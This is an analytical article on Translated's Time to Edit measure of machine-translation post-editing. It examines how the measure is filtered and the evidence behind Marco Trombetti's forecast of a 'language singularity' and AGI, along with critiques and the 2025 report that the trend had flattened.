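# Marco Trombetti's forecast of AGI from the time translators spend editing machine translation

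## Trombetti, Translated and the Time to Edit measure, 1999 to 2022

Marco Trombetti is a computer scientist and the co-founder and chief executive of Translated, a translation company in Rome. In 2022 he showed that professional translators were spending less and less time correcting machine translation (MT). The decline had been nearly linear for years. He argued that if it continued, professionals would soon need no more time to correct a machine's translation than to check a colleague's, a point he calls the language singularity. He also took the trend as a sign of how fast AI as a whole was approaching human intelligence. In December 2025 he reported that the decline had leveled off. The value of both findings as evidence depends first on how Translated measures editing time and which sentences it counts.

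Trombetti met Isabelle Andrieu, a linguist, while he was studying in France. In 1999 the couple founded Translated, one of the first translation services to work purely over the internet, as he recounts in *The approaching singularity*, an interview in the trade magazine MultiLingual. He also co-founded Pi Campus, an investment fund. He first presented the editing-time data in September 2022, in a keynote at *The 15th Conference of the Association for Machine Translation in the Americas* in Orlando.

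The data come from Translated's daily business. Trombetti told the trade publication Slator (2022) that the company took up post-editing, in which a human translator checks and corrects a machine's draft, in 2002. The software at the time used hand-written rules. Statistical systems came next and learned which phrases correspond from large collections of human translations. Neural systems followed, and these predict a translation one word at a time from the whole source sentence.

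Translators do this work in an editor that splits a document into segments, usually sentences, and suggests a translation for each. Translated built its own editor, Matecat, in a project that the European Union funded from November 2011 to October 2014. The project's fact sheet, MateCat's *Machine Translation Enhanced Computer Assisted Translation* (2012), lists as partners the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, an Italian research institute, and the universities of Edinburgh and Le Mans. Matecat became open-source software in 2014. Translators outside the company can use it for free in return for sharing their corrections, and Translated logs how long they spend on each segment. As Trombetti explains in *How Close Are We to Removing Language Barriers in Healthcare* (2022), a second EU-backed project led in 2017 to ModernMT, an "adaptive" system that learns from each correction immediately, without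 retraining.

### Seconds instead of wording

Researchers have mostly scored machine translation (MT) by comparing texts. BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) counts how many short runs of words a machine's output shares with a human reference translation. Edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, such as the machine's draft into the translator's final version. Both worked tolerably while MT was bad. But a sentence has many correct translations, and a good one can differ greatly from the reference. Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft judged in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) that comparison with references is nearly useless once MT comes close to human quality.

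Trombetti objects that scores based on edit distance miss mental effort, which editing time reflects. A translator may struggle for a long time to understand a sentence and then change a single character. Two machine translations may both be acceptable as they stand, but one is awkward and takes far longer to approve.

Independent evidence supports him on this. Terribile (2023), in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, analysed 90 million words that 879 linguists translated or post-edited for another company, TranslateMedia, in 11 language pairs. Post-editors worked more slowly when they changed more characters in the machine translation, but the correlation was only moderate (−0.37, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation). It weakened to −0.19 when she also counted changes to suggestions from earlier translations. She concluded that edit distance cannot stand in for productivity.

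Translated settled in 2011 on Time to Edit (TTE):

TTE = seconds a professional spends checking and correcting a machine-translated segment ÷ number of words in the source segment

A 20-word sentence that takes 40 seconds scores 2 seconds per word, a pace of 1,800 words an hour. Lower is better.

*Measuring User Productivity in Machine Translation Enhanced Computer Assisted Translation* (Federico, Cattelan and Trombetti, 2012) is an early academic source for the measure. In the study, 12 professionals translated legal and software texts from English into German or Italian, using a commercial editor at their usual workplace. They saw matches from a translation memory, a database of earlier translations, for every document, and suggestions from Google Translate for half of them. The machine translation suggestions saved them 27% of their time on average, with individual savings from 4% to 52%.

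TTE also depends on things other than MT quality. In the same test, with MT switched on, a segment took about 4 seconds plus 3.6 seconds for every word. By that formula, a 5-word segment takes 4.4 seconds per word and a 25-word segment takes 3.7, with the same software and the same people. A company's TTE would therefore fall if its customers started sending longer sentences. TTE also depends on the translator. In *Recommending Machine Translation Output to Translators by Estimating Translation Effort*, Mathur, Ruiz and Federico trained a separate model for each translator to predict TTE.

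### The 2022 data

*This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI*, which Translated released in December 2022, draws on more than 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelance translators working in Matecat. The texts include literature, technical documents and transcribed speech. The target languages are English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, which Translated chose because they have plenty of training data and machine translation already worked well in them. An automated ranking system picked the translators for each job, and the company kept only the jobs they delivered at high quality.

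No academic study of post-editing is nearly as large as this dataset. But Trombetti told Slator that about 10,000 translators produced 90% of the data, so the average mostly reflects a core of regular contributors, who may well have become faster at post-editing simply through years of practice.

Translators chose their own MT engine, at first Google's statistical system (2015 to 2016), then Google's neural one, and from 2018 increasingly ModernMT. The TTE line therefore reflects whichever MT this group preferred at the time, not the progress of a single system. Translated had expected a visible drop with each new type of model but found a smooth decline, probably because translators switched at different times. According to ModernMT's *The March Towards AI Singularity and Why It Matters*, translators were not obliged to use MT and did so only where it helped. The average may therefore exclude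 suggestions they ignored, which would be a further source of selection.

Translated also deliberately excluded several kinds of work. The last column below gives the inferred effect on the average, for which the company published no figures.

| What Translated left out | Its reason | Likely effect on average TTE |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that translators did not edit | They carry no information about TTE | Raises it |
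| Sentences above 10 seconds per word | Interruptions or unusual complexity | Lowers it, most in the early years |
| Sentences with a translation-memory match | The aim is to test MT alone | Raises it |
| Large customers' jobs | Customised models make TTE far better than average | Raises it |
| Adaptation between variants, such as British to American English | Not representative of translation | Raises it |

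Some limit on time is unavoidable, because software cannot distinguish a translator who is thinking from one who has taken a break. In a Czech experiment reported in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021), Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues logged one case of 1,482 seconds per word. They capped thinking time at 10 seconds per word and warned that the choice of filter significantly affects the result. Trombetti and his co-authors set the limit at 30 seconds in 2012, while Translated used 10 in 2022. The stricter limit probably works against Trombetti's case, because more sentences must have exceeded 10 seconds when MT was worse. Dropping them makes the early years look better than they were and the later improvement look smaller.

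### The sentences nobody had to correct

The exclusion of unedited sentences is harder to reconcile with the forecast. Trombetti told Slator that his target is 1 second per word because a translator takes about that long to approve a perfect translation. But the average that is supposed to reach this target leaves out translations approved without changes. It therefore also leaves out his own best example, the pair of acceptable sentences of which one is awkward and slow to approve.

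Suppose, for illustration, that all sentences are equally long and that translators spend 3 seconds per word on sentences they edit and 1 second per word on those they leave untouched. At first they leave 20% of sentences untouched, so the true average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6 seconds per word. If MT improves until they leave 60% untouched, the true average falls by almost a third, to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 seconds. The filtered average covers only edited sentences, so it stays at 3 seconds and the chart shows no improvement.

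The filtered average can even rise as MT improves. From the same starting point, if half of the edited sentences need light editing (2 seconds per word) and half need heavy editing (4 seconds), the filtered average is again 3. Better MT will presumably fix the easy cases first. If every lightly edited sentence becomes perfect, only the heavily edited ones remain in the sample, and the filtered average rises from 3 to 4 while the true average falls from 2.6 to 2.2.

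Excluding sentences that needed no correction therefore does not explain the decline that Translated observed. If anything, the real saving was larger than the published one, since the time fell even among sentences that still needed work. The exclusion is a problem for the end point, however. Correcting a sentence means reading it and then changing something, so if reading and approving alone takes 1 second per word, the average over corrected sentences should level off somewhere above 1 second, however good MT becomes. If the curve flattens, MT may have stopped improving, or most of the improvement may now be happening in sentences the curve leaves out.

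Translated says the filter was necessary to compare TTE across years. It may also have had a sound practical motive, since a log doesn't show whether a translator approved a sentence carefully or clicked carelessly. Federico and colleagues discarded anything faster than half a second per word for that reason in 2012, but they did not list a filter for machine suggestions that translators accepted unchanged. Translated did not publish the yearly share of untouched sentences next to the TTE line, which would have helped readers considerably in judging the filter's effect.

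The 1-second figure also looks fast beside measurements from elsewhere. Zouhar and colleagues gave 15 professional post-editors a mix of English–Czech translations without telling them which came from a human. The human version took 3.2 seconds per word to edit, and the output of 13 MT systems took between 4.1 and 8.3. Terribile reports that at TranslateMedia, the middle half of jobs in which a second linguist revised a human translation ran at 1,200 to 3,870 words an hour, or about 0.9 to 3 seconds per word. Colleagues' translations are not perfect, so checking them includes some correcting. These numbers do not carry over to Matecat, where the texts, the editors and the method of timing are different, but they suggest that the benchmark needs to be measured in Matecat, on colleagues' actual work, before anyone can say how far MT is from it.

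### What else could have made translators faster

Translated names two influences on TTE besides MT quality and calls both negligible over the long run. One is the editing software, whose effect the company puts an order of magnitude below a typical TTE value. It adds that the time translators take to approve perfect translations stayed stable over the years, and would have fallen if Matecat had been speeding them up. The 2012 experiment gives some support: Federico and colleagues thought that screen layout and keyboard habits could shift editing time by half a second per segment, or 0.025 seconds per word in a 20-word sentence.

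That defence is decent but incomplete. Stable approval times rule out faster reading and clicking, but they are little evidence about features that speed up the correcting itself. Any software effect should also be compared with the change in TTE, not its level. Warner, in *The Great Gap*, a 2023 magazine feature, reports a fall from well over 3 seconds in 2014 to around 2 in 2022. A software effect of 0.2 seconds would be only a tenth of a TTE of 2 seconds, but it would account for roughly a sixth of that fall.

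The other influence is the quality that translators deliver, since they can save time by correcting less. Translated checks this with errors per thousand (EPT), the number of linguistic errors that reviewers count in each 1,000 translated words, and reports that EPT did not change significantly over the period. This is the right kind of check, but it does not cover a change in who was translating. Two people can deliver equally clean text at very different speeds. At TranslateMedia, Terribile found wide gaps between linguists' average speeds, and the gaps in words per hour were wider for post-editing than for translation from scratch. If Translated's ranking system got better at finding quick translators, or regular translators got quicker with practice, TTE would fall even if EPT stayed the same.

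A few very fast jobs can also distort an average. In English-to-Polish work at TranslateMedia, post-editing looked 18% faster than ordinary translation, but when Terribile set aside a small group of extremely fast jobs, it was slower in the remaining 89%. Translated published an average line without the spread around it or a breakdown by language, type of text or translator, so outsiders cannot check whether the same people doing the same kind of work sped up at the same rate.

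Better MT may not reliably mean faster editing. In the Czech experiment, output from the system with the lowest BLEU score took 5.1 seconds per word to edit, while output from one of the highest-scoring systems took 6.5. For six of the 13 systems, correcting the output took longer than translating from scratch. Part of this is surely noise, because the test had only 99 segments and a slow editor on one document could worsen a system's result. Part of it may be that BLEU fails to measure quality, as Trombetti himself believes. Translated's billions of edits average out the noise, but not a slow drift in texts or people, because such a drift is in every year's data.

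### Does equal time mean equal quality?

Claims that machines had matched human translators were familiar long before TTE. In 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM expected to perfect Russian-to-English MT within five years. The best-known modern claim came in March 2018, when Hassan and colleagues announced that Microsoft's system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores people give a set of machine translations and a set of human ones. In their test, bilingual crowd workers scored one sentence at a time on a slider from 0 to 100. The team acknowledged that a system at parity could still make errors and that the result might not extend to other languages or subjects.

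Within months, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, retested the same translations by asking professional translators whether the human or the machine version conveyed the Chinese text better. On single sentences, the professionals chose the machine's version 50% of the time and showed no significant preference. On whole articles, they chose it 37% of the time and clearly preferred the human's. In one article, the human translator called an app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine, which translated one sentence at a time, gave the app three different names, though no single sentence looked wrong. Evaluators have since changed their methods accordingly. In the field's main annual comparison of systems, professional annotators now judge translations of whole documents, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation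 Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025).

TTE handles the problem in this dispute fairly well, because a translator in Matecat works through a complete job and has to correct the app's name, which adds to the editing time. But TTE measures the work of fixing an error, not the harm the error would do if it stayed. A 10-second repair in a 500-word article would add only 0.02 seconds per word, while a reader who meets three names for one product may be unable to follow the text at all.

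They also depend on what the editor notices and cares about. In the 2012 test, some translators accepted suggestions that were correct but clumsy, and others spent time polishing them. Neural MT makes this worse because it reads smoothly even where it is wrong. Christopher Kurz, head of translation management at the German wind-turbine maker ENERCON, made that point to Warner in 2023. He also objected to measures the industry had designed just for machines. He wanted MT judged by the standards for human translators, including whether the text follows the client's style guide, which MT could not do at the time.

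Of Translated's own figures, EPT comes closest to such a standard. In 2022 the company counted about 50 errors per thousand words in raw MT, about 10 after one translator had reviewed it and 5 after a second. Raw MT thus had five times as many errors as text that one professional had checked. By then, TTE had already fallen about halfway from its 2014 level to the 1-second target.

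## The 2022 forecast, from editing time to AGI, and the objections to it

Trombetti gave his Orlando keynote for the users' and providers' track of the AMTA conference, whose proceedings list no paper by him, so the fullest account of the forecast is the report that Translated released in December 2022. *The Speed of Progress Towards Singularity in AI*, a press release the company issued that month, added that at the current rate it would take about six years for professionals to spend as little time editing a machine's translation as a colleague's.

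The forecast claims that TTE is falling in a straight line, that it will reach 1 second per word (the language singularity) around 2028, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, will follow. Each claim needs its own evidence. Trombetti stated the last one most directly in an interview with Digital CxO, a technology site for executives, saying that once machines had mastered language, he expected "immediately after, probably general artificial intelligence".

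Trombetti was more cautious elsewhere. In TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023), he limited the forecast to the top ten languages and to texts of average complexity. He thought machines had already reached the forecast level in a few languages and specialised fields, but might never reach it in some rare languages. He told Warner that Nepali and Swahili were much further off than English and Spanish. In a keynote at SlatorCon Remote, an online conference for the translation industry, he showed the same decline in editing time, but Slator reported that he also said "we are still very far from the solution". He compared the computing capacity behind translation models to a mouse's brain and said the models learned ten times less from data than people do.

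### What would count as the language singularity

The date depends on the definition, and Trombetti and his company have used several. The simple version, which he gave Slator at the end of 2022, is that a professional needs less time to edit a machine's translation than to edit another professional's. In its December report, Translated compared the machine's translation with a colleague's that needs no editing, which is the source of the 1-second figure. On its blog, ModernMT (Translated's MT subsidiary) wrote that the colleague's translation "may or may not require editing".

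Checking a colleague's real work, mistakes included, might take 1.5 seconds per word. If editing time fell in a straight line from 2 seconds in 2022, it would reach 1.5 seconds in 2024, more than two years before it reached 1 second. The simple definition is therefore easier to meet than Trombetti's 1-second threshold.

He also told Slator about a stricter version, which the company uses internally to avoid fooling itself. The machine must make fewer than 5 minor errors per 1,000 words, about what a professional and a reviewer achieve together. It must deliver in under 500 milliseconds and cost less than a thousandth of the price of human translation. This version limits speed and cost because, in his view, Translated could already build a much larger model that would beat human translators in some uses, but nobody would buy it at ten times their price.

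Machine translation already roughly met the price condition. Trombetti put its cost at tens of dollars per megabyte of text, and the cost of human translation at 10 to 20 cents per word. A megabyte of English is around 170,000 words, which would cost $17,000 to $34,000 at human rates. That is 850 to 1,700 times the cost of machine translation at $20 per megabyte.

The error condition was much further from being met. Raw MT had about 50 errors per 1,000 words, and that count had to fall by about 90%, while TTE had only to halve. There is no particular reason to expect both in the same year. A wrong ending or a missing comma counts as an error but adds very little to the editing time.

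The translation entrepreneur Adam Wooten preferred the strict version to most talk of a singularity. In *Human Translation Skills Needed Today and After the Singularity*, he pointed out that under this version machines replace the translator only in producing the first draft, and people could still prepare the source text, customise the engine and check the result.

### A straight line or a flattening curve

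TNW reported that editing time fell from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to 2 seconds in 2022, and most coverage repeated those two figures. The drop of 1.5 seconds over seven years is about 0.21 seconds a year. At that rate, editing time would reach 1 second per word in about 4.7 more years, which points to late 2026 or 2027. Translated's own trend line reaches 1 second slightly later, around 2028, presumably because the company drew it through the whole series and not just the two endpoints.

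Trombetti has given different starting figures for TTE. He told Slator that it stood at 4.55 seconds in 2007, but elsewhere he has started from four. The year 2007 may be a slip, because in the same conversation he said that Translated had been collecting the data for 12 or 13 years, which means since about 2010. If 4.55 seconds is right for 2007, TTE fell by 0.13 seconds a year until 2015 and by 0.21 afterwards, so progress sped up. If the figure belongs to 2011, when Translated adopted the measure, TTE fell by 0.26 seconds a year until 2015, so progress slowed afterwards.

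The linear trend also cannot continue indefinitely. Falling by 0.21 seconds a year, TTE would reach zero in 2031, but checking a text always takes some time. Trombetti puts the minimum at 1 second. His forecast therefore requires TTE to keep falling at the same rate until it reaches that minimum and then stop abruptly. That is possible, but a gradual slowdown is at least as plausible, since the last remaining errors are likely to be the hardest to eliminate.

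The same two figures fit a gradual approach perfectly well. In 2015 TTE was 2.5 seconds above the minimum, and in 2022 it was 1 second above. The excess thus shrank by 60% in seven years, or about 12% a year. If it keeps shrinking by the same proportion, then

TTE = 1 + 2.5 × 0.4^((year − 2015) ÷ 7)

This curve is an illustration worked out here from the two published figures. Neither Translated nor its critics proposed it.

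| Year | Straight line (seconds per word) | Flattening curve (seconds per word) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 2018 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
| 2022 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2025 | 1.36 | 1.68 |
| 2028 | 1.00 (minimum already reached) | 1.46 |
| 2040 | 1.00 | 1.09 |

Between 2015 and 2022, the straight line and the flattening curve are never more than 0.17 seconds apart. Changes in the editing software or in who was translating could plausibly have moved the average by that much. After 2022 the two separate quickly. On the flattening curve, TTE comes within a quarter of a second of the minimum in about 2033 and within a tenth of a second only around 2040, but never reaches it. Translated could have tested its full series for a dip below the straight line around 2018, but it did not compare the two shapes in its report. The data up to 2022 are much better evidence for a steady decline than for any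 particular date when it would end.

### What each further gain costs

The most direct attack on the straight line was *The path to signularity is not linear*, from Logrus Global, another translation company. Its author had watched Trombetti extend the line to 2028 at SlatorCon and called the extrapolation "definitely incorrect". The paper argues that each halving of an AI system's error rate takes far more resources than the last, so editing time should fall more and more slowly, and the language singularity might never come. The author also drew a red curve over Trombetti's chart that bends away from his line.

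The evidence was a test of two translation models, a small one called Marian and a very large one from Meta. Logrus Global scored both before and after fine-tuning (further training on text from the relevant field), using hLEPOR, an automatic measure of how closely a translation matches a human reference.

| Model | hLEPOR before fine-tuning | hLEPOR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Marian (7.6 million parameters, by Logrus Global's count) | 0.37 | 0.49 |
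| Meta's WMT21 model (4.7 billion parameters) | 0.48 | 0.60 |

The large tuned model had about 600 times as many parameters as the small tuned one and scored 0.11 higher on hLEPOR. Logrus Global took this as a sign of sharply diminishing returns. But two models are too few to establish the shape of a curve, and hLEPOR is a reference-based score, a kind Trombetti distrusts. It is also unclear how many seconds of editing a gain of 0.11 would save. The company's longer account of the test, *Tuning Meta AI megatransformer ain’t so easy*, describes the tuned model's improvement over the baseline as significant.

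The table is also partly favorable to Trombetti. Fine-tuning the small model helped about as much as making it 600 times larger, and the small tuned model slightly outscored the large untuned one. Translated's strategy was to have its system learn from translators' corrections, which is closer to tuning than to increasing model size. Logrus Global's figures are evidence against scaling up as an efficient way to improve quality, but they are much weaker evidence against Translated's strategy.

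Translated accepted the premise about costs. Its December report, which was not a reply to Logrus Global, hypothesized that the line had stayed straight because each unit of progress takes exponentially more resources than the one before, and resources had been growing exponentially too. Suppose that each cut of 0.2 seconds takes twice the resources of the previous cut. If resources double every year, TTE falls by 0.2 seconds a year and the line stays straight. If they start doubling only every two years, the fall slows to 0.1 seconds a year and the last second takes ten years instead of five.

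So the disagreement is about whether the resources would keep growing fast enough. Translated listed three of them. Computing power was doubling every two years. Algorithms had become 44 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2019, according to an OpenAI estimate for image recognition, not translation. The number of words translated was growing by only 6.2% a year, which means it would take more than 11 years to double.

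Data looks like the weak point, and Trombetti partly acknowledged this. He told Slator that MT could no longer improve from web text: "We've reached the plateau there." Further progress would have to come from professionals' corrections, which Translated collects in large numbers but which cannot increase as fast as the number of computer chips. When Slator's host asked whether post-editing had also reached a plateau, Trombetti said he saw none and expected productivity to double again in about five years.

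Trombetti contrasted his method with that of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the idea of a technological singularity. Kurzweil estimated how much computation and data human-level AI would need and asked when they would be available. Trombetti did not claim to know what was needed, and measured what was happening instead. This spares him a lot of guesswork, but the chart alone is no reason to expect the next five years to resemble the last seven.

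Logrus Global was overconfident in the other direction. It argued that many different curves would fit data of this quality and that nobody could tell which fitted best, but then declared it certain that the right one was decelerating. Trombetti allowed for more uncertainty than his chart showed. He conceded to MultiLingual that the approach to the language singularity might be "more complex" and take more years, though he still expected people alive now to see it.

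### From translation to AGI

Translated described the link between translation and AGI in different ways. According to the December report, many AI researchers believe that solving translation is "the closest thing" to producing AGI. According to the press release, they believe that the two are "equivalent", which is a much stronger claim. ModernMT called translation "AI-complete", a term for problems that a machine could solve only with human-level intelligence, and concluded that progress in MT was a good proxy for progress towards AGI. None of the three texts names the researchers.

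A serious argument for this is that writers leave a great deal unsaid, and a translator has to fill it in from knowledge of the world. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) quotes a newspaper report from the early days of the field with a good example, in which a woman taxies her plane on the apron and then goes home to do housework. To translate "apron", one has to know that airports have paved areas of that name, and the mention of housework suggests the wrong meaning. Translating every text that people might write would therefore seem to require most of what people know.

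History also supported Trombetti's view. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, began as a translation system. Google researchers presented it in 2017 and OpenAI used it for the first GPT in 2018, so TNW exaggerated when it wrote that many years separated the two. Still, Trombetti's remark to TNW that MT is "a good predictor of what is coming next in AI" was a fair description of those years.

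But a method can spread from translation to other tasks without a translation system acquiring other abilities. ModernMT could presumably learn from the surrounding words which meaning of "apron" fits near a plane, but this would not enable it to plan a flight. The language models that did become versatile learned from text of all kinds, and learned to translate in the process. The argument from world knowledge also applies to a machine that can translate anything, whereas Trombetti's milestone is an average over mostly commercial work in a handful of well-resourced languages. Routine sentences could bring that average close to 1 second even if the machine still had trouble with difficult ones.

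Trombetti's caveats make the inference from translation to AGI harder to defend. If machines had already matched professionals in some languages and fields by January 2023, as he told TNW, they had done so without becoming generally intelligent. He could answer that a narrow field needs only a narrow model of the world, but the same may be true of texts of average complexity in ten languages. His view that the language singularity may never reach some rare languages is also hard to reconcile with AGI. People learn those languages, so a machine that matched people across most intellectual tasks should be able to learn them too.

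The word "singularity" makes much of this gap easy to miss. For Kurzweil it meant runaway progress that transforms human life. In a release of 20 December, Translated (2022) defined the singularity in AI as the point at which AI will equal human intelligence, and in the same paragraph offered editing times as a measure of the speed of progress towards it. Trombetti's term "language singularity" is clearer, but readers who saw only the report's title, which refers to singularity in AI, could easily miss the difference.

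Translated also sells the technology that the chart makes look good. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and few other companies could have collected them. But its commercial interest did lead the company to present the chart as a measure of progress towards AGI while also crediting its own product, and those claims are hard to reconcile. ModernMT wrote on its blog that the gains came largely from its "superior architecture" and that public MT engines could not easily replicate them. If so, the chart mainly tracks one company's product and workflow, and it is a poorer gauge of how fast AI in general is advancing.

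### Headlines, and a forecast from 1954

The general technology press picked up the story in early 2023, with headlines more sensational than the articles. Popular Mechanics ran a headline saying humanity might reach the singularity within seven years. According to Futurism, the article itself acknowledged that researchers widely dispute what would count as the singularity or AGI. Futurism added that the forecast relied mainly on one number, which a translation company had naturally taken from its own part of the AI industry. It was "not totally convinced" that this was a sound basis for predicting a singularity by 2030.

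PC Gamer ran the most alarming title, *Machine translation startup predicts humanity's impending obsolescence*, though Translated had made no such prediction. The writer, Katie Wickens, doubted that better language models could forecast a singularity with so many facets, and joked that she knew plenty of people who understood language without showing other signs of intelligence. She also said the data tracked Translated's own algorithm, though the early years mostly reflect Google's. TNW called the singularity a vague concept and Trombetti's definition of it questionable, but considered MT "a compelling barometer for AI progress".

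These objections concern AGI and the meaning of the word, and within that scope they are sound. The journalists largely accepted the straight line, while Logrus Global disputed it but did not challenge the link to AGI.

Warner compared the forecast with the one from 1954. On 7 January of that year, Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English using a vocabulary of 250 items and six rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, said that in "five, perhaps three, years" machine translation "in important functional areas of several languages" might well be an accomplished fact. This prediction, which Hutchins quotes from the press of the time, is more guarded than the promise of perfect translation within five years. Dostert's qualifications resemble Trombetti's limits of the top ten languages and average complexity,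 and both are easy to omit when repeating the forecasts.

The evidence in 1954 was far weaker. The team had written dictionary entries specifically for the demonstration's more impressive sentences, and Hutchins concludes that the system could never have been expanded to general coverage. Dostert also wanted to attract research money, and he succeeded. After a decade of disappointing results, the funders set up a committee, ALPAC, which complained in 1966 that people still had to edit the machines' output extensively.

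Trombetti was extrapolating from years of paid work by professionals, and he had something Dostert lacked: a measurement that kept running after the forecast.

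## What happened to the trend, 2024 to 2026

Translated launched Lara, a translation system built on a large language model, on 4 November 2024. The company reported progress in errors and gave no figure in seconds for Time to Edit (TTE). Translated's *The Power of Languages* (2024) reports that Lara took 1.2 million GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to train and made 2.4 errors per 1,000 words. The company planned to use 20 million GPU hours in 2025 to get closer to the language singularity.

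Translated also changed the target. *Introducing Lara, a Breakthrough Translation AI System* (2024) defines the language singularity as the point at which top professionals spend as much time reviewing the AI's translation as a peer's. The company's progress chart placed that point at the level of the best 1% of translators, whereas the 2022 target had been the level of any professional colleague. Although the new target was harder, Translated expected to reach it sooner, in 2025, with a more powerful version of Lara.

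The count of 2.4 errors per thousand words (EPT) is probably not comparable with the 2022 figures, although it is less than half the limit of 5 in Trombetti's strict definition of that year and about a twentieth of the count for raw machine translation (MT) at that time. According to Translated's *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities*, the newer count covers only chats, customer reviews and product descriptions. Lara translated these texts, as did median and top-1% professionals working without MT, and other professionals marked the errors without knowing who or what had produced each version. This compares Lara fairly with people on the same material, but chats and reviews may be easier to translate than the documents behind the 2022 figures, and the rules for marking errors may have been different.

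Another test in the same document makes it hard to accept 2.4 as Lara's general error rate. Translated took 300 English sentences from projects in tourism, finance and technology, had four systems translate them into nine languages, and asked three professionals whether each translation was suitable for professional use. At least two of the three approved 65% of Lara's translations, against 54% to 58% for Google Translate, DeepL and OpenAI's GPT-4o. At 2.4 errors per 1,000 words, only about one 20-word sentence in 20 would contain an error, but the professionals rejected seven in 20. Either these texts were much harder to translate, or some translations with no countable errors were still not good enough to deliver.

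Models improved in 2025, but Translated did not announce that it had reached its target. In June, Translated's *Introducing Lara V2* (2025) reported that experts preferred the new version's output up to 46% more often than the old version's. In December, Trombetti returned to the subject of editing time and reported bad news.

### The flattened curve

On 4 December 2025, Trombetti spoke at ai-PULSE, the cloud company Scaleway's conference in Paris. According to Scaleway's *Insights from ai-PULSE 2025*, he showed that progress in MT quality had slowed for the first time since 2010. The time professionals needed to correct MT output had levelled off after falling steadily for years. This pushed the projected "human singularity", which Scaleway describes as the point when a translation needs no correction, into the early 2030s.

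Neither Scaleway's account nor Translated's own page, *Translation and the Limits of Today's AI* (2025), gives the TTE values, the year the curve began to bend or the rules for choosing sentences. The size of the slowdown is therefore unclear. A curve that stopped falling at 1.9 seconds per word and one still falling slowly from 1.4 would both look flat beside the old straight line.

Trombetti blamed the design of current models rather than a lack of data or computing power. His 2025 talk, *Translation and the limits of autoregressive transformers*, is named after that design. An autoregressive model writes one small piece of text at a time, choosing each piece based on everything before it. He named three weaknesses in this design.

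One is tokenization, in which software cuts a text into whole words or fragments of words, called tokens, before a model processes it. The cuts depend mostly on how often letter sequences occur in the training text and have little to do with meaning. A rare word may be split into several fragments that also occur in unrelated words, and the model must infer their combined meaning from context.

He also said that these models cannot reason and decode (write out their answer) at the same time. A model writes the beginning of a sentence before it has worked out the end, and it can't go back to change a word. "Reasoning" models get around this by writing notes before they answer, which takes time and money. A human translator thinks and revises while typing.

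His last complaint was that models learn only from what people have already written. A model trained to reproduce old translations has no chance to try different ones and learn whether they work better.

Translated's answer is DVPS, a research project that it coordinates. Scaleway describes DVPS as an open foundation model, a general model that others can build on. According to Scaleway, it will take a new approach to tokenization, reason in parallel in "latent space" (in the model's internal numbers, without writing the steps out as words) and learn from experience while in use. In Pulse 2.0's *Translated*, an interview published by August 2026, Trombetti described DVPS as a five-year, €29 million EU project in which 20 institutions build AI that learns from images, sound and sensors as well as text. He hopes that such models will need less text and so help languages that have little of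 it. The two descriptions overlap only in learning from experience, and adding images, sound and sensor data would not by itself solve the problems with tokens or with writing in one direction.

### Other reasons for the curve to level off

In 2022 Logrus Global had predicted that the trend would bend, because each further gain takes more resources than the last. Trombetti's explanation is different, but outsiders would have trouble telling the two apart. By July 2026 Translated reported that Lara's training had taken more than 10 million GPU hours, at least eight times the 2024 figure. If a company uses that much more computing and editing time barely changes, its design may have reached a limit, or further gains may simply need more resources, as Logrus Global argued. Training a new design with similar resources would help to decide between these explanations.

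The flattening could also come from the way Translated selects its data. The 2022 chart left out every sentence that translators approved without changes, and it is not known whether the 2025 chart did the same. If it did, and translators left 65% of Lara's sentences unchanged (the share that professionals approved in the 2024 test), the chart would show editing times only for the hardest 35%.

Easy texts may also be disappearing from translators' work. In a playbook for business customers, Translated reports that the software company Asana reached a 70% automation rate. The 2022 chart excluded large customers, so Asana would not have affected it, but smaller customers can also stop paying people to check easy texts. The texts that professionals still edit would then be harder than those of 2022.

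A curve may also flatten because it is near its floor, which may well lie above Trombetti's 1 second per word. Recent evaluations suggest that good systems leave editors little to correct in some languages. In the human evaluation in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), MT systems scored above the human reference translations on accuracy. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) examined the translations that human judges had rated best in the 2025 edition of WMT, the field's main annual comparison of systems. These averaged almost 99 points out of 100 from English into Chinese, but only 83 into Icelandic. They are the best outputs from many systems, so no single system is that good. Still, when a translation is close to the top of the scale, an editor's remaining changes may have more to do with taste than with mistakes, and people will still have preferences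 as MT improves.

Trombetti may be right about the architecture, but an average given without its values or filters is not enough to show that, and each of the other explanations would produce a trend of the same shape.

### Lara Think and Lara 3

A month before the talk, the company had announced a reasoning model called Lara Think. According to Translated's *Toward Universal Understanding* (2025), it made 50% to 60% fewer errors than the standard version and received grades 40% higher from human evaluators. Both announcements can be true, because Lara Think was only in beta testing and can hardly have affected the editing times of ordinary jobs, and because halving the errors does not halve the time it takes to read the text.

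Lara Think also missed the speed and price limits in the strict 2022 definition by a wide margin. It took up to 10 seconds and cost about as much as a professional translation. Translated said its quality was approaching that of a single human translator on user-generated content in the most widely spoken languages. This is puzzling, because a year earlier the company had said that the original Lara already made fewer errors than the median professional on the same kind of content. The company may have compared Lara Think with better translators, or an overall grade may reflect faults that an error count misses. Either way, the 2024 error count now seems to overstate the original Lara's quality.

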